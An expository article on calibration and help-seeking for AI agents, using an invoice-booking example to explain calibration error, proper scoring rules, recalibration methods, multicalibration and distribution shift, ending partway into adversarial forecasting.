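# Proving that an AI agent knows when it may be wrong and asks for help: guarantees, assumptions and methods

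## What calibrated confidence and well-timed requests for help mean

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as searching records, editing files or sending messages. Most current agents run on a large language model. Agents make mistakes, and often a person or a stronger model is available who could prevent some of them. An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence turn out right. It seeks help well if it asks when help would improve the outcome and seldom otherwise. Weather forecasters, statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this problem. They have proved guarantees for some versions of both calibration and good help-seeking, always under assumptions about the data, the helper or the agent.

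For example, an agent enters invoices into a company's books and has to pick the right supplier account for each one. It can book an invoice alone or first ask the one available bookkeeper. She knows every account and takes about a minute to answer a question.

### Monitoring and control

For each invoice, the agent has to estimate the probability that its pick is right and then decide what to do about that estimate. Psychologists call the estimating *monitoring* and the deciding *control*. Together they make up metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) sets out this distinction for human memory. Remembering happens at an "object-level", and a "meta-level" contains a model of how it is going. Monitoring passes information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control acts in the other direction. Control returns no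 information about the object-level, so it needs monitoring as well.

An agent can fail at judging its own confidence or at acting on that judgment, and either failure can occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students studied each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly, and then recalled 49%. The students may have misjudged how well they knew the items, or they may have judged well enough and stopped early anyway. We can't tell which from the score alone. Similarly, an agent that books an invoice to the wrong account without asking may have had 95% confidence in that account, or it may have had 40% and no rule for acting on a low number. The survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, cites work on language models in which a usable signal of likely error was present but often failed to change what the model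 did, a problem that better confidence estimates would not help much.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Let X stand for a case (the invoice and whatever else the agent sees), f(X) for the agent's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and Y for the result, which is 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, call f perfectly calibrated if

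E[Y | f(X) = a] = a, for every value a that f takes.

E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among the cases where". So among all invoices with confidence 0.8, the average of Y, which is the share of right picks, must be 0.8.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence on a particular invoice differs from the true probability for that invoice. Gupta and colleagues prove that a forecast is perfectly calibrated exactly when the cases can be sorted into groups so that the forecast for each case equals the average result in its group. Forecasting the true probability is therefore perfectly calibrated, with each distinct case as its own group, and so is forecasting the overall average, with all cases in one group. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two calibrated forecasters can give tomorrow's chance of rain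 as 60% and 30% without contradiction, because they average over different sets of days.

Averaging can also hide poor calibration within subgroups. An agent that is right on 80% of the invoices it marks with 0.8 confidence might be right on 95% of the domestic ones and 40% of the foreign ones, if foreign invoices make up about a quarter of the total. Gopalan and Hu give the medical example of a model that predicts disease risk correctly across the population but wrongly for patients with a certain history.

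Real agents are never perfectly calibrated, so one needs a measure of the error. The usual one is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard recipe: sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose the agent has booked ten invoices and got seven right:

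| Confidence | Invoices | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13, so the agent's confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average. It is too low in the top two rows and too high in the bottom one.

ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of about 0.104 for nine answers with scattered confidences, using five bins. With ten bins, the same answers give about 0.18, or 0.24 if an answer with confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above that boundary instead of the one below. ECE can be unstable even without bins. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster that gives 50% to everything and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero.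 If it raises its forecasts slightly in the cases that turn out right and lowers them slightly in the others, its ECE jumps to almost 0.5, although the forecasts have hardly changed and are, if anything, more useful. An ECE figure therefore means little unless the bins and the number of answers are also reported.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a second agent makes the same ten picks, seven of them right, but gives 70% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and the share right are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. That is better than the first agent's ECE, but the second agent's confidence can't help anyone choose which invoices to take to the bookkeeper, because it is the same for every invoice.

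It lacks *discrimination*, meaning its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 20/21, or about 0.95, for the first agent and 0.5, the same as a coin toss, for the agent that always gives 70%.

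A weather forecast that repeats the historical average for the date is "calibrated by construction" (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*), but it often lacks sharpness, meaning that it spreads its probability too widely to be of much use.

Calibration is useful for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu prove that a person who treats a perfectly calibrated forecast as the true probability, and acts accordingly, does at least as well as with any other rule based on that forecast alone. But even the best such rule may be poor. For example, if the forecast is always 70%, every fixed rule based on it takes the same action every time.

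A measure that rewards both properties has existed since 1950, when the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast p by its squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. It is easy to check that he found one. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

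q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when p = q, so the best policy is to report the true probability. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*, and it is *strictly* proper if no other report does equally well. Absolute error is not proper. When q = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1, so a system trained on that score would learn to overstate its confidence.

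ECE is not proper either. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an ECE of at least 1/3, measured on the actual outcomes. A forecaster who always reports 50% has an ECE that shrinks toward zero as the number of cases grows. Training or selecting an agent on calibration error alone therefore pushes it toward a constant, uninformative forecast.

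The first invoice agent has a Brier score of 0.091, and the agent that always gives 70% has a score of 0.21. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reviews the standard decomposition of such scores, in which the Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall average.

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
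|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.024 | 0.143 | 0.21 | 0.091 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

(Miscalibration is smaller here than the ECE of 0.13 because the Brier score squares the gaps.)

The trade-off also appears in real data. Resin re-examined methods for adjusting the confidence of image classifiers after training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the method with the lowest calibration error cut miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009 (scores are multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven models). But it also more than doubled the Brier score, from 0.781 to 1.832, and raised the share of misclassified pictures from about 5% to 11%. An earlier study had rated this method the best based on its calibration error.

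Poor calibration is easier to repair than an inability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treat calibration and accuracy as separate properties, and all four combinations of having or lacking them occur. An agent that separates right from wrong well but states the wrong numbers needs only a table that converts each stated confidence to the observed frequency of being right. Such a table can't help the agent that always gives 70% separate right from wrong, because it would assign every answer the same new number.

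### Missed and needless requests

A *missed request* is a case in which the agent acted alone although help would have improved the outcome. A *needless request* is one in which it asked although help would not have. Since the bookkeeper is always right, help improves the outcome on exactly the three invoices that the agent would get wrong:

| Policy | Requests | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|
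| Never ask | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always ask | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| First agent, asks below 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent, asks below 0.7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

An agent can avoid every needless request by never asking, or every missed one by always asking. Neither policy takes any judgment, so a guarantee about one kind of error is worth little unless it also limits the other. The agent that always gives 70% can do no better than these two policies or a random mixture of them. If it asks about five invoices picked at random, it will on average miss 1.5 requests and make 3.5 needless ones. With the same number of questions, the first agent misses none and makes two needless ones. Which of the first agent's two cut-offs is better depends on what a wrong booking costs compared with a minute of the bookkeeper's time.

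Some tests of agents now count both missed and needless requests for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), gives programming agents tasks in which several necessary pieces of information, called blockers, have been removed or obscured. It measures missed requests by recall, the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, and needless ones by precision, the share of its questions that bear on a blocker. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking fifty questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. The harmonic mean gives recall and precision equal weight, however harmful a mistake or burdensome a question may be.

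In the invoice example, being wrong and needing help coincide only because the bookkeeper never errs. If she would have picked the same wrong account, asking her would not help, even though the agent was wrong. Even a true and relevant answer doesn't always change what the agent should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, test agents that plan such things as drivers' schedules while a human operator holds facts that the agents lack. They use optimization software to work out which of those facts change the best plan. An agent can plan just as well without the others. So to decide when to ask, an agent needs some estimate of what the helper would add, even if its confidence in its own answer is perfectly calibrated.

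### Three kinds of assumption

No method can guarantee calibration or well-timed requests for help without some condition. The proofs use three main kinds of condition, which differ in what they require of the world and of the agent.

The most common assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. For the invoice agent, this fails when the company starts buying from a new country. Gupta and colleagues assume that the labelled cases used to adjust confidence and the new case all come independently from the same distribution. A slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, is that the cases are equally probable in any order. Theorists call results that assume nothing more about the distribution *distribution-free*. These results can guarantee only approximate calibration, for instance that the confidence lies within 0.05 of the true frequency with probability at least 90%, because even the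 overall average must be estimated from a finite sample.

Other proofs assume nothing about how cases arise, not even that they follow a probability law, but they require the agent to learn the outcome after each forecast. Gopalan and Hu credit the classic result to Foster and Vohra, who showed in 1998 that a forecaster can keep its total calibration error over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3). This total is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, it is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the error per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Because the theorem requires feedback, it does not apply to invoices that the agent books alone and nobody checks.

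A third group of proofs concerns Bayesian agents, which start with a set of hypotheses about the world, give each a weight (the *prior*) and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. These proofs assume that the true hypothesis is in the set. If its starting weight is one in a thousand, the agent gives any sequence of outcomes at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, defines a forecaster's loss as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this score, the agent's total loss can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the sequence. This guarantee is very strong, but it depends on an assumption that nobody can check from inside the agent, and the real world may well be more complicated than any hypothesis in the set.

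Many results about asking for help measure success by *regret*, which is how much worse the agent does than a comparison policy, usually that of a *mentor*. A mentor is a helper who, when asked, shows or takes the action they would choose. If the agent books 100 invoices and gets nine wrong where the bookkeeper, as mentor, would have got two wrong, its regret is seven mistakes. Sublinear regret means the agent's average regret goes to zero over time, though the total may still include a mistake that nobody can undo.

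*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a weaker language model that keeps a running estimate of its own chance of success and defers to a stronger model when it expects to gain by doing so. The paper's regret bound depends on how well calibrated that estimate is, and in a simulation the method fails when calibration is poor. The proof does not establish whether the signals inside current language models are calibrated well enough for the method to improve results, so this has to be tested by experiment.

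## Calibrating confidence with held-out examples

Developers can often correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. They collect cases that it did not see in training, check whether it was right on each, and fit a rule that converts its stated confidence into a corrected one. Statisticians call this *post-hoc calibration*. It could help current language models, whose confidence exceeded their accuracy on average in a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

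For the invoice agent, the bookkeeper might check 1,000 past invoices. Each invoice gives the agent's confidence and a 1 if its pick was right or a 0 if it was wrong. The standard methods need only these pairs of numbers.

### Four standard corrections

*Temperature scaling* works on log-odds. A confidence p has log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 2.94. (Neural networks compute a number like this, called a logit, before they produce a probability.) The method divides z by a single number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability:

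q = σ(z/T), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

With T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. To choose T, a computer searches for the value with the lowest total logarithmic loss on the held-out examples. If the model picks among many options, it divides all their logits by the same T. This keeps the options in the same order, so the model's answer does not change.

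*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b, in q = σ(az + b). Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Changing b moves every confidence up or down, which helps if the agent is overconfident even when its stated confidence is 50%. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.73 and 0.5 becomes 0.38.

*Histogram binning* divides the confidence scale into bins, finds the share of right answers among the held-out examples in each bin, and uses that share as the corrected confidence for every later case in the bin. It does not assume that the correction follows any particular curve. If the agent was right on 68 of the 100 held-out invoices with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, its corrected confidence for the next invoice in that range is 0.68. The bins can have equal widths, or the developer can set the boundaries so that each holds about the same number of examples,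 which avoids nearly empty bins.

*Isotonic regression* sets the bins from the data. Among all corrections in which the corrected confidence never falls as the original confidence rises, it picks the one with the smallest squared error. The usual algorithm, *pool adjacent violators*, sorts the examples by confidence, starts with each example's own outcome, and averages neighbours wherever a value is higher than the next one. Suppose six invoices, from lowest to highest confidence, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so both become 1/2. That is still higher than the 0 that follows, so all three become 1/3. The fitted values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

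*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression has zero calibration error on the examples used to fit it. That alone gives little assurance about new cases. In the example, the method gives 100% confidence based on two invoices. But it has no settings to tune, and its calibration does not depend on the true relation being monotone, as *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves the first nontrivial distribution-free bound on its ECE. The proof shows that the method can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different values from n examples. For 1,000 examples, the limit is about 88 values, so each value is based on at least eleven examples on average.

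The simplest method often does best in practice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared several of them on image and text classifiers. These are some of the ECEs, in percent:

| Task and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 100 classes (CIFAR-100, ResNet 110) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| Pictures, 1,000 classes (ImageNet, ResNet 152) | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
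| News articles, 20 classes (20 News) | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| News articles, 8 classes (Reuters) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, and all three methods made it slightly worse. More flexible methods can make calibration much worse. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling that mixes the logits of all classes, had 10,100 parameters to fit on CIFAR-100 from 5,000 held-out pictures, and it raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. Researchers still use the same basic methods on language models. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and one other curve to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

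Platt scaling with a positive a keeps all confidences in the same order, so an agent that always takes its 50 least certain invoices to the bookkeeper will take the same 50 after the correction. Scaling changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent uses a fixed cut-off. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.67, so an agent that asks below 0.7 would now also ask about invoices that originally had a confidence of 0.8.

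### How many examples binning needs

Histogram binning has a guarantee that is easy to derive. Suppose a bin holds m held-out examples. Let π be the true frequency of right answers in that bin, and π̂ the share observed among the m examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent outcomes strays from its expected value, gives

P(|π̂ − π| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

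With B bins of m examples each, the chance that at least one bin is off by more than ε is at most B times as large. Setting 2B exp(−2mε²) equal to α and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2m) ).

So with probability at least 1 − α, the corrected confidence in every bin is within ε of the true frequency. For ten bins and α = 0.1:

| Examples per bin | Examples in total | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
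| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.016 |

At a minute per invoice, the bookkeeper would need about 17 hours to check 1,000 invoices and about a month of full-time work to check 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many examples. Being surer of the bound takes far fewer extra examples. With 100 examples per bin, going from 90% to 99% certainty only widens ε from 0.16 to 0.19. Using fewer bins also reduces the error. Two bins of 500 examples each give an ε of 0.06, but they leave the agent with only two confidence levels.

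The bound holds for any model and any distribution, as long as the held-out and future cases come independently from the same distribution. It also requires the developer to fix the bins without looking at the examples used to estimate the frequencies. Gupta and colleagues therefore use some of the held-out examples to set the bin boundaries and the rest to estimate the frequencies, which leaves less data for each step. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, found this loss practically significant on a credit default dataset, and proved a guarantee for using the same examples in both steps.

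Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval than necessary for bins where the agent is nearly always right, because it allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses. Gupta and colleagues use a bound that depends on the observed variance. If 990 of 1,000 answers in a bin were right, their bound gives an ε of about 0.028 instead of 0.05 (again with ten bins and α = 0.1). The extra precision is useful because an agent would usually act alone in these bins. Gupta and colleagues also prove a version that stays valid if the developer keeps adding examples until the interval is narrow enough. Hoeffding's bound does not allow this, since it assumes that m does not depend on the results.

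*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) combines a curve with bins. Its method fits a scaling curve, then reports the curve's average value in each bin. In the paper's experiments, the squared error of histogram binning grew roughly in proportion to the number of bins, while that of the combined method hardly changed. On synthetic data chosen to illustrate the benefit, with ten bins and 3,000 examples, the combined method's squared calibration error was about a fifth of that of the curve alone.

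### Why scaling has no distribution-free guarantee

No bound like the one for binning exists for temperature or Platt scaling. Gupta and colleagues prove this with three theorems that connect calibration to two other ways of expressing uncertainty. Here, a *confidence interval* is a range that has at least a 1 − α probability of containing the true frequency of right answers among cases with a given score. A *prediction set* is a set of outcomes that has at least a 1 − α probability of containing the actual outcome. For a single pick, the possible outcomes are "right" (1) and "wrong" (0), so a set containing both gives no information.

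Their first theorem shows that calibration and confidence intervals are nearly equivalent. If a confidence of 0.8 is within 0.05 of the true frequency, then 0.75 to 0.85 is a confidence interval for that frequency. Conversely, if each score has a confidence interval, reporting the midpoints as confidences keeps the calibration error to at most half the width of the widest interval, with the same probability.

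The second theorem connects intervals to prediction sets. If no single score has positive probability, so that scores essentially never repeat, then a method whose intervals are valid for every distribution must produce intervals that also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. The interval from 0.75 to 0.85 contains neither, so a distribution-free method can seldom return an interval that narrow.

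Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, had proved the corresponding result for the probability of each individual case, building on earlier work by Vovk and others. Suppose that no two invoices are alike and that the agent has a 50% chance of being right on each. In a second world, half the invoices are certain to go right and the other half are certain to go wrong, with no pattern to distinguish them. Samples from the two worlds look the same, however large they are, because no invoice appears twice. The true probability in the second world is always 0 or 1, so a valid interval there must contain 0 or 1. Since a method has no way to distinguish the worlds, its intervals in the first world must also contain 0 or 1, even though the true probability there is 0.5.

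Barber also calculates the minimum average length of the intervals. If the true probability is 0.5 for every case, intervals with 90% coverage must have an average length of at least 0.9, no matter how much data there is. One could do equally well by ignoring the data and returning the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. The minimum average length falls to 0.5 if the agent has a 90% chance of being right on every case, and to 0.05 if it has a 99% chance.

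Gupta and colleagues' third theorem applies this to recalibration. Distribution-free calibration requires a score with at most countably many *level sets*, which are the groups of cases that share a score. Countably many means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a score can take only countably many values, some values must recur, and outcomes accumulate for them. If it can take every value in an interval, then under some distributions no exact value recurs, and the true frequency for any value cannot be estimated from the data. Binning meets the requirement by giving many cases the same score. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive a) do not reduce the number of level sets, because they always turn two different scores into two different corrected scores.

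This limits how small an error scaling can guarantee. If scaling guaranteed calibration within ε, it would also give intervals of width 2ε for the original scores. But for some distributions, the average width of such intervals must be at least 0.5 − α. So with α = 0.1, no guarantee can have ε below 0.2, even with unlimited data.

Computers store only finitely many numbers, so every score technically has countably many level sets. This helps little when a score has so many possible values that almost none recur in a realistic sample, but an agent that states whole percentages has only 101 possible scores. Temperature scaling can still fail for that agent because the curve it fits may have the wrong shape. For example, if the agent is right 70% of the time when it says 50%, temperature scaling leaves the 50% unchanged however many examples it gets.

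Scaling can still work well in practice. The theorem shows that it fails on some distribution, and real data may look nothing like that distribution. If answers with similar scores have similar chances of being right, a smooth curve can pool information from neighbouring scores. This is one plausible reason why a single fitted number did so well on the image classifiers. Developers can also test the scaled scores on fresh examples, although Gupta and colleagues note that binned ECE underestimates the error of methods with continuous output. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel, so a low ECE after temperature scaling is only evidence about averages over bins.

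(Prediction sets do not face the same obstacle. Conformal prediction can produce informative distribution-free sets from any score.)

### Calibration within groups

Good calibration overall can hide large errors within groups. Suppose the agent assigns 0.8 confidence to 1,100 invoices and gets 80% of them right overall, but is right on 760 of the 800 domestic ones (95%) and 120 of the 300 foreign ones (40%).

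*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed *multicalibration* for such cases. It requires approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap, as "foreign", "over $10,000" and "new supplier" do. The main concern was discrimination. A lender could predict that everyone in a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who are well able to repay.

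Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use a version of multicalibration based on squared error. For each group, they square the gap between stated confidence and observed frequency at each confidence level, then average over the group's cases. The result must be less than α divided by the group's share of all cases, so the limit is looser for smaller groups. With α = 0.01, the limit for a group that makes up 1% of cases is 1, the largest possible error, so the guarantee is worthless for that group.

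The basic algorithm patches the scores one piece at a time:

1. Round the scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For every combination of a group and a score, find the gap between the score and the share of right answers. Square it and multiply by the combination's share of all cases.
3. Take the combination with the largest result, and move its score to the observed share, rounded to the grid.
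4. Repeat until every group is within its allowance.

In the example, with a fine enough grid, the algorithm would first lower the scores of foreign invoices from 0.8 to 0.4 and then raise those of domestic invoices to 0.95. When groups overlap, a later patch can partly undo an earlier one. For instance, correcting the scores of large invoices also changes the scores of large foreign invoices, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends.

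The patching does end, because each patch reduces the squared error. If the score for some cases is v and the true frequency is v + Δ, moving the score to v + Δ lowers their average squared error by Δ². The patch for the foreign invoices lowers the total by 300 × 0.4² = 48, and the patch for the domestic ones by 800 × 0.15² = 18, so the total falls from 176 to 110. The total can't fall below zero, and while any group exceeds its allowance, some patch will lower the total by at least a certain minimum. Rounding undoes a little of the reduction, but not enough to matter. Detommaso and colleagues state that the patching takes fewer than 4/α² rounds, or 400 for α = 0.1.

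Multicalibration can also improve the agent's requests for help. Before the patches, the agent had the same confidence in its answers on all 1,100 invoices, so any fixed cut-off sent either all or none of them to the bookkeeper. After the patches, an agent that asks when its confidence is below 0.5 asks about the 300 foreign invoices, 180 of which it would have got wrong. It still misses 40 errors among the domestic ones. Plain calibration can't separate the invoices this way, and multicalibration does so only if the developer picks groups that differ in how often the agent is right.

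The price is more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration. The error here is the largest ECE over the groups, with each group's ECE weighted by its share of cases. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 takes 100 examples for plain calibration and 1,000 for multicalibration. The original algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure, would take ten million. (Plain calibration is so cheap partly because always stating the overall average satisfies it.)

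The lower bound comes from a problem with roughly 1/ε kinds of case, in which a small, carefully chosen collection of groups forces a multicalibrated forecaster to learn the true probability for nearly every kind. Learning each probability takes about 1/ε² examples, so the total is about 1/ε³. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough, because one can sort the cases by which groups they belong to and estimate a separate frequency for each combination. But the number of combinations can double with every group, so this is practical for three groups, with at most eight combinations, and impractical for twenty, with up to about a million.

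A small sample can't ensure calibration on every individual case. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that protecting every possible subgroup would require essentially perfect predictions. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can group the invoices that went wrong and complain that the agent was overconfident on them, when it may just have been unlucky. The groups therefore have to be ones that someone could have identified beforehand from the available data. Barber's result leads to the same conclusion, because if every invoice is its own group, each group has at most one outcome, and a single 0 or 1 is very little evidence about a probability.

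### Multicalibration on language models

Questions put to a language model don't come sorted into groups such as "foreign invoice", so Detommaso and colleagues created groups by clustering similar prompts and by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics. They tested four models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the average Brier score was 0.305 before correction and 0.252 after the basic patching algorithm. Histogram binning without groups did better, at 0.230, because patching overfits by repeatedly making corrections based on very few examples. The researchers then made the patches cover larger sets of cases, used a Platt-style curve for each patch, and stopped when the error on separate examples no longer fell. These changes lowered the score to 0.225.

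But a single two-parameter curve with no groups reached 0.228. Results by subject look similar. For law questions, the average squared calibration error fell from 0.126 to 0.0085 with the improved algorithm and to 0.0096 with the single curve. So most of the benefit came from ordinary recalibration rather than from the groups.

Better groups can add more. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, grouped answers by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises a claim or weighs several plausible answers. They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Among computer-security questions with a corrected confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, which looks fine. However, when the reasoning had considered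 several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. This one example involves fewer than a hundred answers, but the Brier scores on four full benchmarks point the same way:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
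| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Plain binning again accounts for most of the improvement, but here the groups also clearly help. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. The method only needs features of the written reasoning that correlate with errors, so it can work even if that reasoning doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. However, these tests covered question answering, and an agent's mistakes over a long task may correlate with different features.

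### When the new cases are different

All of these guarantees assume that the held-out examples resemble the cases the agent will meet. Suppose the company expands abroad, and half of the invoices marked 0.8 are now foreign. If the agent is still right on 95% of the domestic ones and 40% of the foreign ones, its accuracy at that confidence falls to 67.5%. A correction fitted to the old mix would still give 80%.

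This is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the mix of cases changes but the chance of being right on any given case does not. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) explains that covariate shift violates the assumption behind ordinary post-hoc calibration. The usual remedy is to weight each held-out example by how much more common that kind of case is in deployment than in the held-out set. Here each foreign invoice gets a weight of 1.83 and each domestic one 0.69, and the weighted share of right answers is 67.5%, as it should be.

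Gupta and colleagues prove that weighted binning is calibrated under covariate shift if the weights are known exactly and lie between two positive limits. The error bound grows with the square of the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In the example that ratio is 2.67, so the bound is about seven times as wide, and restoring its original width would take about fifty times as many examples. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual loss of precision may be much smaller.

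In practice one has to estimate the weights. This requires a sample of the new cases but not their right answers, so it takes none of the bookkeeper's time. But the guarantee becomes much weaker. Gupta and colleagues show that the error goes to zero as the data grow if the estimated weights converge to the true ones, and no method can ensure this convergence without further assumptions about the two distributions.

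Weighting cannot correct for some changes. If the company starts buying from a country that is absent from the held-out invoices, there are no examples to give more weight to. If it reorganises its supplier accounts, the agent's chance of being right on the same invoice changes, and nobody can detect this from the invoices alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines these conditions for language models that grade other models' work. It treats them as separate hypotheses to test, because a weighted correction can fail simply because the weights are badly estimated.

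Multicalibration can make a correction more robust if the groups capture something that stays the same across settings. Fedorova and colleagues found that each of their predictors worked best on the benchmark it was fitted to, but those using reasoning groups also transferred well to the others. This may be because a sign of hesitation means much the same thing on a trivia question as on a medical one. Detommaso and colleagues warn, however, that their guarantees do not hold for prompts written by an adversary.

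An agent that asks for help can also cause a shift itself. If the bookkeeper sees only the invoices the agent brings to her, new outcomes come only from low-confidence cases. The agent could become badly overconfident on the rest without anyone noticing. Weighting can't fix this, because those cases include no checked examples to weight. A simple solution is for her to also check a random sample of the invoices the agent booked alone. With ten confidence levels and 1,000 checks at each, Hoeffding's inequality again gives an error of about 0.05, provided the agent's accuracy did not change while the checks accumulated. If it keeps changing, the developer needs a method that adjusts after every outcome and does not assume exchangeability.

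## Calibrated forecasts for arbitrary sequences

Some forecasting methods adjust after every outcome and stay calibrated even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Theorists usually describe this as a game between a weather forecaster and a "rainmaker". Each day, the forecaster picks a probability of rain and the rainmaker decides whether it will rain, before either sees the other's choice. The rainmaker knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts and outcomes, and tries to make the forecasts miscalibrated. An adversary rarely picks the invoices an agent handles, but a guarantee for every sequence also covers new countries, reorganised accounts and any other change that breaks exchangeability.

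### Rain whenever the forecast is below 50%

In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a sequence in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days that share it, which is 100% for forecasts below 50% and 0% for the rest. The gap is just as large when the forecasts are grouped into only two bins, one for those below 50% and one for the rest. Such a sequence exists for any deterministic method, meaning one that always gives the same forecast after the same history, because each forecast can be worked out in advance.

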